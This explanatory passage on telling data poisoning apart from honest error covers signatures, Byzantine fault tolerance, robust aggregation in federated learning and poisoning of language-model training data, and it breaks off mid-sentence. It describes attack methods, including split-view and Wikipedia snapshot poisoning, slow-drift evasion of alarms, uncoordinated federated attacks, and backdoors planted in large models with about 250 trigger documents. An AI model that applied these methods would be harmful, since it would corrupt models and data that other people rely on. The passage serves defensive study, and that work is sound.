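A sender's record is useful only if the receiver knows which data came from that sender, and a *digital signature* can show this. The sender's software computes a *hash* of a file, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one character. It then combines the hash with a secret key to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the file is exactly what someone with the secret key signed.

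*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency with other American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends signing the original data and having anyone who changes it sign the new version. It also recommends recording where data came from and who has changed it, known as its *provenance*, in a log that allows additions but no deletions.

Signatures and provenance show where data came from and whether it has been altered, but not whether it is true or was sent in good faith. If the lake's 1,000 thermometers with the faulty calibration file signed every reading, all the signatures would be valid. A liar's signatures would also be valid, as would those of a thief who had stolen an honest sender's key. A failed check doesn't show motive either, because disk damage and forgery both change the hash.

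Hashes do stop *split-view poisoning*. Some training sets are lists of links to images on other people's websites. When a site's owner lets its address expire, an attacker can buy the address and put something else there. The NSA estimates that controlling enough of a dataset for an effective attack costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 in one. If the list includes a hash of each original file, anyone who downloads a replacement will notice and can discard it. They will also discard files whose owners have honestly corrected a mistake, since the hash shows only that the file has changed.

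A hash can show whether data has changed since the hash was computed, but it can't reveal poison added earlier. Wikipedia publishes copies of its text at known times, so an attacker can edit pages just before they are copied and leave editors no time to undo the changes. Researchers estimated that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The NSA suggests copying pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for people to review them. Such a review would also catch some honest mistakes.

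Ordinary web pages usually have no trusted earlier version to compare with. For these, the NSA suggests relying on agreement, for example by trusting an image's caption only if the two appear together on many websites. That works against an attacker who controls a few sites, but a single mistake can also spread to many places, as "vegetative electron microscopy" did. Provenance can show that many copies have one origin, so that the receiver counts them once. A receiver who finds one bad lake reading can also use provenance to find the other 999 that used the same calibration file.

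Signatures do not show how many people are behind the data either. If anyone can create a key for free, one attacker can sign 1,000 reports with 1,000 different keys and appear to be 1,000 people.

### Planning for silence and falsehood separately

Engineers who run a service on several computers, called *replicas*, plan for failures without finding out why each one happens. The replicas must agree on the order in which they carry out requests, even though the network may delay messages. This takes 2f + 1 replicas if up to f of them may crash, and 3f + 1 if up to f may be *Byzantine*, meaning that they may send anything, whether from malfunction or malice.

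Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues (2009), in *UpRight Cluster Services*, set separate limits for two kinds of failure. In an *omission* failure, a replica fails to send some messages but sends nothing incorrect. Every other failure is a *commission* failure. A service that must keep working with up to u failures in all, of which at most r are commissions, needs

2u + r + 1

replicas. With r = 0 this is the 2u + 1 for crashes, and with r = u it is the 3u + 1 for Byzantine failures.

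The formula comes from a short calculation. With n replicas, the service can't wait for more than n − u replies, because the other u replicas may never respond. It therefore has to accept a decision that n − u replicas support. Any two groups of that size share at least 2(n − u) − n = n − 2u members. If at least one shared member follows the rules, the two groups cannot approve conflicting decisions. Since r replicas may lie, the groups must share at least r + 1 members. This requires n − 2u ≥ r + 1, so n must be at least 2u + r + 1.

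For u = 3 and r = 1, the formula gives eight replicas. Any two groups of five then share at least two members, and at most one of these lies. With only seven replicas, two groups of four might share a single replica, which could send each group different information. Tolerating three crashes would take seven replicas and tolerating three liars would take ten, so protection against one liar requires one extra replica instead of three.

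Clement and colleagues classify failures by behaviour, whatever their cause. If a replica sends wrong answers because its data became corrupted, that is a commission failure, and if a saboteur unplugs a machine, that is an omission failure. They set separate limits for the two types because they expect omissions to be more common. They also warn that there may be no feasible way to tolerate closely linked failures, such as when a software bug lets an intruder take over every replica. Agreement among replicas does not show that their input is true, since eight replicas can all correctly process the same false temperature.

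In the lake example too, setting separate limits on missing and false reports gives a tighter bound on the error. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 thermometers go silent for reasons unrelated to their readings, and another 1,000 send false values. The receiver has 7,000 reports, a seventh of them false, and the median can be wrong by at most about 0.21 degrees, apart from random error. If all 4,000 faulty thermometers could send false values, the median could be wrong by 0.97 degrees.

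### When to exclude a source

A receiver that suspects a source has to decide whether to keep using it. Let p be the probability that the source is hostile given the evidence, H the harm from keeping a hostile source, and L the loss from excluding an honest one. Excluding the source is better than keeping it if

pH > (1 − p)L,

which is the same as p > L/(H + L).

Suppose one source in 1,000 is hostile, and a test flags 95% of hostile sources and 2% of honest ones. Among 10,000 sources, it flags about 9.5 of the ten hostile ones and 200 of the 9,990 honest ones, so a flagged source has only a 4.5% chance of being hostile. If keeping a hostile source does 50 times as much harm as excluding an honest one, the receiver should exclude any source whose chance of being hostile is above 1/51, or about 2%, which includes every flagged source. If it does only ten times as much harm, the threshold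 is about 9%, and the receiver should keep the flagged sources.

In the first case, excluding flagged sources is the right decision even though more than 95% of them are honest. A receiver that excludes a source on this basis has no grounds to accuse it of anything.

An honest source can also send bad data, so L is the value of its good records minus the harm from its mistakes. L may be very large for the only hospital that treats a disease. It may be negative for a wildly inaccurate thermometer, in which case the receiver should exclude the thermometer whatever the sender's motives.

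The receiver often has a third choice, which is to limit how much a source can influence the result. Suppose L is 1, H is 50, and a limit cuts the harm from a hostile source to 5 but loses 0.2 in information when the source is honest. The table gives the expected loss for each choice if a second test has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent.

| Evidence | Chance that the source is hostile | Keep | Limit | Exclude |
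|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, not flagged | 0.005% | 0.003 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| One test, flagged | 4.5% | 2.27 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Both tests, flagged twice | 69% | 34.7 | 3.5 | 0.31 |

With these numbers, the receiver should keep a source whose chance of being hostile is below about 0.4%, limit it between there and about 14%, and exclude it above that. The second test adds this much evidence only because its errors are independent of the first test's. If both tests react to unusual data, an honest hospital with unusual patients will fail both, and the second result adds little.

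An attacker could exploit a strict exclusion rule by sending suspicious records in a competitor's name to get the competitor excluded. Signatures prevent this unless the attacker has stolen the competitor's key.

### Repairs that depend on the cause

If the receiver corrects bad data instead of discarding them, the right correction can depend on the cause of the error. Abdelmaksoud and colleagues point out that replacing a deliberately inflated income with a common value may not undo the manipulation. Suppose an applicant earns $30,000 but claims $60,000, and similar applicants typically earn $45,000. Substituting the typical figure still gives the applicant a $15,000 advantage. Abdelmaksoud and colleagues recommend using a plausible lower value when the error looks intentional. If the applicant just mistyped the income, the typical figure would be a reasonable guess.

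Once someone has identified the lake's faulty calibration file, the receiver can easily correct the 1,000 readings by subtracting three degrees, which makes them as good as any others. The same correction would work against an attacker who added three degrees, but only until the attacker noticed and chose another number.

The cause also determines how much data the receiver must correct or discard. If the cause is a software bug, the receiver can correct only the records that passed through that software. If an intruder has taken over the source, the receiver may have to discard everything sent since the break-in, even records that look normal, because coordinated poison can look normal too.

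Other remedies work whatever the cause. The NSA recommends adding more non-malicious data to outnumber a small amount of poison, which would also dilute honest errors. This works only if the new data are cleaner than the old, because adding data with the same share of bad records does not lower the error floor. Checking a suspicious income against a payslip also corrects the figure whether the applicant lied or made a mistake, and it avoids penalising an honest applicant based on a guess.

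### Errors and attacks in EU law

The European Union's AI Act sets separate requirements for errors and attacks in high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring and medical devices. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that come from interaction with people or other systems. Suggested measures include backups. Developers of systems that keep learning after release must also reduce the risk that biased outputs return as inputs. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system by exploiting its vulnerabilities, including measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

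These are legal terms, and machine-learning researchers describe the same problems in different terms. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect the two vocabularies, partly to help the people writing standards and guidelines for the Act.

A hospital that uses an outdated code book falls under paragraph 4, but it is unclear whether a hospital that is authorised to join a federated project counts as an "unauthorised third party" if it deliberately mislabels its scans. Developers can usually avoid the question, because they have to design the system to meet both requirements and do not need to classify each bad record.

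The distinction affects how developers can show that they comply. In July 2026 the European Union added a rule for products that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, its security law for digital products. A product that meets certain conditions in that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The rule does not cover Article 15's requirements on errors and faults.

Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the same regulation postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

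### Drift, poisoning and the patient attacker

For a system already in use, the NSA guidance distinguishes poisoning from *data drift*, the natural change in the system's input over time. A gradual change is more likely to be drift, while an abrupt and dramatic one is more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want quick and significant results.

One of the guidance's examples of drift does not fit this rule. If a data supplier switches from miles to kilometres, the change is honest, but every recorded distance rises by 61% as suddenly as it could in an attack.

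A patient attacker can also exploit the rule by changing the data slowly. Suppose the lake stays at the same temperature, and the receiver raises an alarm if the average of all 10,000 reports differs from the previous week's average by more than 0.05 degrees. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.014 degrees, so false alarms are rare. An attacker who controls 1,000 thermometers makes them read 0.1 degrees warmer each week, which raises the average by only 0.01 degrees a week. After 30 weeks the average is 0.3 degrees too high, as it would be with the faulty calibration file, and there is only about a 7% chance that the alarm has gone off.

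The usual remedy for drift, which the NSA recommends, is to retrain regularly on the latest data. This keeps a system accurate when the world really is changing, but it makes a slow poisoning attack worse, because the system learns the attacker's values and each week's slightly poisoned data become the standard for judging the next week's.

Comparing each week with the first week instead would easily expose a rise of 0.3 degrees. But a real lake warms in spring, and the receiver could not distinguish that warming from the attack by the average alone.

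The receiver can do better if signatures show which readings came from the same thermometer. It can then subtract each week's median from every reading, which removes most of the seasonal change, and look for a trend in each thermometer's readings. Over 30 weeks, each of the attacker's thermometers rises by almost 0.1 degrees a week compared with the median. That is more than four times the standard error of such a trend, so most of them would stand out even among 10,000 thermometers. However, ageing sensors can drift in the same way. Inspecting a few of the thermometers would probably explain the trend sooner than collecting another 30 weeks of readings.

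## Shared model updates in federated learning

In federated learning, the server has to combine updates from hospitals without seeing their scans or knowing which hospitals made mistakes and which want to do harm.

### One round of training

The internal numbers of a model are its *parameters*. In each round, the participants, or *clients*, receive the current parameters, and each client calculates a *gradient*, which lists how fast the model's error on that client's data would rise if each parameter increased. The server combines the gradients and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction:

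new parameters = old parameters − γ · F(g₁, …, gₙ),

where gᵢ is the gradient from client i, γ is the step size and F is the rule that combines the gradients. In ordinary federated learning, F is an average. (Clients often take several steps on their own before they report the total change.)

Each round of federated learning involves estimating a mean from records, some of which are bad. A record is one client's gradient, ε is the share of clients that misbehave, and the target is the average gradient of the honest clients.

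The earlier theory does not carry over completely, because a project may have ten hospitals and ten million parameters, while the filter for means needs at least about as many records as coordinates. The server can settle for a more modest target, though. It needs only the average of the honest gradients it has received, not the mean of some larger population. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, use a definition of this kind. If up to f of n clients misbehave, F is robust with coefficient κ when

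(distance from F's output to the honest average)² ≤ κ · V,

where V is the largest variance of the honest gradients in any direction. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 1/8 for one bad client among ten. The error therefore depends on how much the honest clients differ from one another.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes attacks that add a small bias in the same direction every round. The bias is hard to detect in any one round but can eventually ruin the model. As a remedy, each client sends a running average of its recent gradients. Averaging reduces the random variation from using different scans each round, which makes the bias harder to hide. It does not reduce the differences between hospitals that have different kinds of patients.

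### Robust rules for combining updates

The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median are common robust rules that are also used to estimate means. The first two treat each parameter separately. Both medians require an honest majority with similar gradients, and the trimmed mean requires a limit on how many clients misbehave. A fourth rule, *Krum*, adds up the squared distances from each gradient to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and uses only the gradient with the smallest total, which assumes that a single client can represent all the others.

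According to *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023), robust rules generally assume that poisoned updates lie far from honest ones and that clients have similar data. The second assumption does not hold in most real projects.

Boudou and colleagues analyse a fifth rule, SMEA (smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging), which is related to the filter. SMEA considers every possible group of n − f clients and averages the updates from the group whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. There are 3,003 such groups when five of 15 clients may misbehave, and more than 10^20 when 20 of 100 may.

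Servers often give more weight to clients with more data. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) points out that the breakdown point of a weighted rule depends on the share of data, not the share of clients. A hospital with 60% of the scans would determine every weighted median by itself. Equal weights prevent this, but then a clinic with 100 scans counts as much as a hospital with 100,000.

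### Bad data and bad messages

A *poisoned client* follows the training procedure on a bad dataset that does not change during training. A *Byzantine client* may send anything. In the worst case, it also reads the other clients' messages, coordinates with other Byzantine clients and changes its behaviour from round to round.

Neither definition depends on motive, so the hospital with the outdated code book is a poisoned client. A computer whose faulty memory reverses the sign of its gradients is a Byzantine client, even though it doesn't watch the other clients, as a Byzantine client is allowed to.

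Farhadkhani and colleagues had earlier found similar guarantees for both kinds of client, but only for the error on the training data. In experiments, models did consistently worse on new data when clients were Byzantine. Boudou and colleagues give the first theoretical explanation. They use *uniform stability*, which is the most that the model's expected loss (its penalty for errors) on any case can change when one record held by one honest client changes. A smaller value is better because the average gap between the loss on training data and on new data can't exceed it.

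They prove how much misbehaving clients add to this measure under SMEA when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). The table leaves out constants and a factor that grows with the number of rounds.

| Misbehaving clients | Poisoned | Byzantine |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than a third | f/(n − f) | At most √(f/(n − f)) |
| From a third to a fixed margin below half | f/(n − f) | √(f/(n − f)) |
| Close to half | f/(n − f) | At least √(f/(n − 2f)) |

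With 49 bad clients out of 100, the last row gives 0.96 for poisoned clients and about 5 for Byzantine ones.

An example based on their proof shows where the difference comes from. Suppose that, for one parameter, five honest hospitals have a gradient of +1 and five have −1, so the honest average is zero. With this loss function, no data, real or poisoned, can produce a gradient larger than 1. Five Byzantine clients send +2. The tightest group of ten consists of these five and the hospitals at +1, so SMEA discards the other five hospitals and returns 1.5. Poisoned clients could not cause this, because their gradients can't exceed 1.

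The Byzantine clients can also react to what they see. If one scan at one hospital were different, the honest average would change slightly, and they could respond by sending an extremely large number instead. SMEA would then discard those numbers and return something close to zero, so changing one scan could determine whether the parameter moves a long way in every round or hardly at all.

Poisoned clients can make training sensitive to single records too, but less so. Suppose three hospitals with 100 scans each have gradients of 0, −1 and 0.99. SMEA, which averages the closest two, returns about +0.5. Changing one scan at the first hospital can move its gradient from 0 to −0.01, which makes the first two hospitals the closest pair and changes the result to about −0.5. The damage is limited because poisoned gradients still come from the loss function and a dataset chosen in advance.

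The training error does not show this difference because it depends on how accurately the server estimates the average gradient in each round, and well-chosen bad data can distort that estimate about as much as arbitrary messages can.

Boudou and colleagues also construct a case in which the error on new data is exactly proportional to the stability measure. If f of the n clients misbehave, the harm from the worst Byzantine attack divided by the harm from the worst poisoning is at least on the order of (n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)). This expression equals 2 when a third of the clients misbehave and exceeds √n/2 when almost half do.

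They tested this case with 15 clients, of which between one and seven misbehaved. Under poisoning, the measured gap between training error and error on new data closely followed their formula, which rises from about 0.03 with one bad client to 0.31 with seven. A purpose-built Byzantine attack did significantly more harm, even when fewer than a third of the clients misbehaved. It is still unknown whether the harm from the two kinds of attack differs by more than a constant factor in that range. The experiment used the artificial problem from the proof, so it confirms the mathematics but does not measure how large these effects would be for a hospital's model.

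A server can limit what a Byzantine client submits by requiring a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. The client would prove that it correctly calculated its gradient from the dataset it committed to at the start. This would expose both a saboteur who invents gradients and a computer with faulty memory, but not the outdated code book or deliberately mislabelled scans, since the gradients in those cases are calculated correctly.

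### The hospital with rare patients

An honest client with unusual data can be indistinguishable to the server from an attacker. Suppose nine of ten hospitals have scans for which the best value of some parameter is 0. The tenth treats a rare disease, and the best value for its scans is 10. If all ten are honest, the best compromise is the average, 1. If the tenth is an attacker that only pretends to have such patients, the best value is 0. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so whatever value it chooses is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

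The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum all give 0 here, which effectively discards the tenth hospital's value. Averaging would give 1, but it would also let an attacker move the result to 100 by claiming a best value of 1,000.

Karimireddy and colleagues turn this argument into a general lower bound. Let δ be the share of Byzantine clients, and let ζ² be a limit on the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. They measure the error by the squared length of the true average gradient at the final model, which would be zero at the best model. For any training algorithm, there are clients for which this error is at least of the order of

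δζ².

In the example, δ is 0.1. The honest gradients have a variance of 9 if all ten hospitals are honest, and the proof sets ζ² at 10. The exact bound in the proof is δζ²/4, or 0.25, which is the square of the 0.5 above.

The two-lakes argument also applies here, with differences between hospitals in place of scatter between thermometers. More rounds of training or more scans from each hospital would not help. The server needs evidence from outside the gradients, such as an inspection of a few patients' records.

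The server can limit the hospital's influence instead of fully keeping or discarding its gradient. *Centred clipping* starts from a guess at the average and pulls any gradient that lies more than a set distance from the guess back to that distance. With a guess of 0 and a limit of 2, the tenth hospital would count as 2 instead of 10 and move the average by 0.2. An attacker could move it by no more than that. Under the exclusion rule, clipping may be the better choice for the only hospital that treats a disease. But the right limit depends on how much honest clients differ, which the server may not know.

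The lower bound does not apply to models with enough parameters to fit every honest client's data at once. The tenth hospital's disease could have its own parameters, so no compromise would be necessary. As training proceeds, all the honest gradients shrink towards zero, and an attacker that keeps sending large ones stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that in this case training can reach the best model despite Byzantine clients.

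Their theorem requires the variance between honest gradients to shrink with the squared average gradient. If a tenth of the clients are Byzantine, the variance must be well below that square. But when nine honest hospitals have zero gradients and the tenth hospital does not, the variance is nine times the square, so the guarantee does not cover a lone hospital with rare patients. A larger model also does not resolve a real contradiction, such as the same scan having an old code at one hospital and a new code at another.

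### What robust rules cost honest minorities

In one test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Karimireddy and colleagues used 20 honest clients and no attackers. They made each successive digit rarer and gave different clients different digits. Krum and the two medians reached only 80% to 90% accuracy, which corresponds to learning the two or three most common digits and ignoring the rest. When every client had a similar mix of digits, the same rules reached about 98%.

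In a second test, every digit was equally common and five of the 25 clients were attackers. All five copied the gradient of the same honest client. Inspecting the copies could not expose them as false, because each was a genuine gradient, but together they gave that client's data six times its proper weight.

The researchers also tried *bucketing*, in which the server randomly divides the clients into small groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. The table shows accuracy when clients have different digits.

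| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, buckets of two | Five copying clients | Five copying clients, buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The plain average does well here only because neither test includes an attacker that sends extreme values. Averaging clients in buckets of two halves the variance between honest inputs, but one bad client corrupts a whole bucket, so the share of bad inputs can double. Bucketing also doesn't help a hospital that is alone in its speciality. In the example with ten hospitals, pairing them gives four buckets at 0 and one at 5, so the median is still 0.

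This can harm people in minority groups. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes work by Touat and colleagues showing that classical robust methods may filter out honest clients with statistically rare data, particularly data from minority groups. Servers can also neglect such clients even when they use no defence against attacks. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that a server that stops waiting at a deadline favours clients with fast connections. It also warns that rewarding clients for improving overall accuracy can undervalue rare data and punish honest clients that do not conform.

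Tests of robust rules typically divide a standard image collection among 20 to 100 artificial clients, according to *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, so most can't show which real institutions would lose accuracy. The paper instead keeps data divided by the hospital it came from and examines which hospitals do. It also compares each attack with a run in which the attacking hospital takes no part. If accuracy falls by ten points when a large hospital attacks, but by eight when it is absent, the attack accounts for only two points. The other eight come from losing that hospital's honest data, so no rule for discarding bad updates could recover them.

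### Defences that claim to tell the difference

Some recent defences aim to reject attackers while keeping unusual honest clients. In *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025), the server learns what honest updates look like during the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds, which the method assumes are free of attackers. In each of these rounds, the server compares the directions of the clients' gradients, sorts the clients into two clusters and treats the larger one as honest. It records the average and standard deviation of the similarity within that cluster. In later rounds, it rejects any client whose similarity score is too many standard deviations from that average.

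Tests of GShield used 50 clients, of which 5% to 25% changed the labels of one class to another. On a network traffic dataset with 25% malicious clients and five safe rounds, the final model recognised 77% of cases in the targeted class, compared with less than 0.3% for four other defences. GShield's advantage was much smaller on images.

GShield does not separate malicious clients from "low-quality" ones, because it rejects both on the same grounds. It can also go wrong in its safe rounds, when every client is assumed to be honest but the server still divides them into two clusters and leaves out the smaller one. A group of hospitals with unusual patients could be in that smaller cluster from the start and so not help define what counts as normal. Sameera and colleagues do not report how often GShield falsely accuses honest clients, and they leave attackers who adapt or collude to future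 work.

*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) relies on a small set of trusted examples that every client must add to its own training data. A model trained as instructed should be confident about these examples, and poisoning tends to lower that confidence. Before training starts, the server builds 100 practice models, some trained honestly and some damaged by known attacks, and uses them to train a classifier to tell the two kinds apart.

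This defence can work against a hostile majority because attackers can't outvote the trusted examples. When 27 of 30 clients were malicious, using seven kinds of attack, and each client held very different data, accuracy on MNIST was 92.9%, compared with 97.3% for plain averaging without attackers. On traffic signs it was 87.3%, compared with 99.2%. The trusted set was only 0.01% of the data, which for MNIST is about seven images, fewer than one per digit.

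The approach also suits the hospital with rare patients better than comparing clients does, because learning about a rare disease doesn't necessarily make a model less confident about common ones. The hospital with the outdated code book might fail, because its labels contradict the trusted ones.

The error rate that Jiang and colleagues report counts attackers that the server accepted but not honest clients that it rejected. They do show that training without attackers converged as well as plain averaging, which suggests that false accusations were not widespread. They also tested the server on the same kinds of attack it had learned to recognise. They did not try an attacker who knows about the trusted examples and keeps the model confident on them while corrupting it elsewhere.

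*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the server has at least two clients known to be honest. The server reduces each gradient to the two directions in which the gradients vary most, then looks for a dense cluster near the known honest clients. Honest clients with unusual data may fall outside this cluster, so a small neural network generates artificial points around its edge that can link nearby outliers to it. The server then repeats the clustering, discards the artificial points and averages the real gradients in the honest cluster.

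On CIFAR-10 images with up to 60% of clients malicious, accuracy stayed above 80% under three attacks, close to the 82% that plain averaging achieved without attackers. With six of the seven other aggregation rules, accuracy fell below 20% under all three attacks.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker that knew the server's method and the honest gradients. It kept its false gradients close to the honest ones in the two directions the server examines and changed them in the others. With the server's method, accuracy was 97.5% when 10% of clients were malicious and 94.7% when 60% were. With the best alternative, accuracy fell to 76.1% at 60%. This is better evidence than a test against fixed attacks, although a different adaptive attack might do more harm.

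The evidence that EnCAgg protects unusual honest clients is weaker. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often it mistakes honest clients for attackers. In a news recommendation task, removing the artificial points lowered performance by only about 0.1 points, so recovering these clients made little difference to the overall score. The method also assumes that honest clients differ less from one another than from attackers. A hospital far from all the others would remain outside the cluster, and the server would discard its update.

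Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for a false accusation rate, because it barely falls when the server rejects the only hospital that treats a rare disease. A better test would track particular honest clients. *FUSE* (2026) partly does this. It presents a defence for systems that give extra weight to clients the model serves badly, and tests whether the defence preserves those clients as well as whether it stops attackers.

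New attacks also keep weakening the assumptions behind defences. Many attacks require malicious clients to coordinate their updates, which is difficult across thousands of phones and may expose them. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) shows that this coordination is unnecessary. Its malicious clients share a goal, but they do not communicate during training, see other clients' updates or know which defence the server uses. The attack still got past eight defences in tests on six datasets. Although the clients acted separately, their errors were not statistically independent, because they all served the same goal.

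Mouri and colleagues found that a trusted dataset on the server can help, but object that federated learning is supposed to keep clients' data off the server. Jiang and colleagues suggest using public or specially labelled examples, which would avoid this objection. Such examples can show whether a hospital trained properly on common diseases, but not whether its labels are right for a disease that no other hospital treats.

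## Shared text and memory among language models

Defenses in federated learning can protect an average. Guarantees about the mean of many records don't directly cover a language model, which learns many separate facts and habits from its training text, or an agent, which may base a decision on a single stored note.

### When the number of bad documents matters more than their share

Larger models train on more text, so if an attacker had to poison a fixed share of that text, larger models would require more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need a fixed share in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or twice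 that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They repeated every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

The poison was meant to teach the model a backdoor, which would make it write gibberish after a certain trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by the rise in *perplexity* after the trigger. Perplexity is roughly how unpredictable each token of a text is, and a rise of 50 meant noticeably damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so their share fell by a factor of more than 20 with little change in the effect.

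Smaller experiments gave similar results. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5% and taught a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true during *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made very little difference.

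This is consistent with the theorems about means. The poison hardly changes the model's average behavior, because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger. But for the same reason, every training example of what follows the trigger is poisoned, much as a few bad reports could ruin the estimate for one stretch of the lake's shore. Adding clean text doesn't dilute the poison unless that text contains the trigger, so the NSA's advice to outnumber poison with good data may not help here.

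A model can also learn an honest error from a few documents. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has no correct use, so before anyone noticed the mistake, sound papers had no reason to include it. A small number of faulty papers was probably enough for a model to learn the phrase, however much sound text about microscopes it was also trained on.

Souly and colleagues tested only narrow behaviours that are easy to learn, and they did not check whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives realistic fine-tuning. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that backdoors planted with one of its two ways of writing the poison lasted through all the later training in models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and that success rose with model size. However, the poison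 made up 0.1% of the training text, more than 600 times the share that was enough for Souly and colleagues' largest model, and an attack counted as successful if it worked once in 32 tries.

The share of poison matters when clean text covers the same subject. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poison with no hidden trigger, made up of contributions to public discussions that favoured one of two rivals. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens shifted the model's preference by 3.0 percentage points, and poisoning 0.1% shifted it by 18.6. Fine-tuning removed more of this effect in larger models, leaving about 40% in the smallest model and less than 15% in one with 1.3 billion parameters. Backdoors may survive fine-tuning better because it changes a model's ordinary answers but not its response to a trigger.

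Broad damage depends on the share as well. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how much the perplexity of clean text rises when a share ε of the training tokens is corrupt. The relative increase is approximately

Δ(ε) ≈ C · ε^a,

where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. A developer worried about general quality can therefore still reason with ε. For a particular fact or behaviour, the developer needs to know how many clean documents bear on it, and for a trigger that nobody has discovered this number is unknown.

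### Models that make the same mistakes

A receiver that doubts one model's answer can ask several others and go with the majority. How much this helps depends on whether their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For 349 models on another 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

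Models from the same company, or built on the same underlying design, agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and design. Replacing the members of a panel with better models therefore reduces individual errors but makes the remaining errors more alike. Model names are also a poor guide to independence. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

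Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than from shared training text. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and if the answer key is mistaken, two models that answer correctly can be scored as agreeing on a wrong answer. A vote among models still fails when most of them choose the same tempting option, whether or not they learned from the same text.

Suppose nine models each get 20% of questions wrong, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when at least five of them are, and the probability of that is

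Σ C(9, k) · 0.2^k · 0.8^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the nine. This comes to 2.0%, a tenth of the error rate of a single model.

Now suppose that on a share s of questions all nine make the same mistake, and on the rest each errs independently at a rate q. To keep each model's overall error at 20%, q must satisfy s + (1 − s)q = 0.2. The majority is then wrong with probability

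s + (1 − s) × (probability that at least five of nine err at rate q).

If s is 10%, q is 11.1% and the majority is wrong 10.1% of the time, five times as often as it would be if the errors were independent. Adding models would reduce only the second term, so the majority's error rate can't fall below s, just as averaging can't remove a shared bias.

The size of s in practice is hard to tell from Kim and colleagues' figures, because those figures describe which wrong answers models choose, not how often models are wrong together. If shared mistakes of this simple kind were the only reason agreement rises from 33% to 60%, s would be about 2.2% for models with a 20% error rate. The table shows how often the majority would be wrong.

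| Questions on which all models share a mistake | Nine models | 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| 2.2% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

In a panel as large as 25 models, even the small value makes the majority wrong about 60 times as often as independent errors would. An attacker who gets one false claim into a web page that all the models retrieve also raises s, and the formula gives the same result as it would for an honest mistake on that page.

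Using one model to check another has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This method overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the one supplying the key, especially those from the same company, because mistakes the models shared were marked correct. They also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés, around 20% got none.

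### Errors inherited through synthetic data

Models' errors also become alike when one model learns from text another has written. Suppose a model estimates the lake's temperature from 10,000 good readings with a standard deviation of 1 degree, so its typical error is 0.01 degrees. It then generates 10,000 synthetic readings, scattered around its own estimate with the same standard deviation, and a second model learns only from those. The second model inherits the first one's error and adds an independent error.

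Since the variances of independent errors add, after t generations the typical error is

√t × 0.01 degrees,

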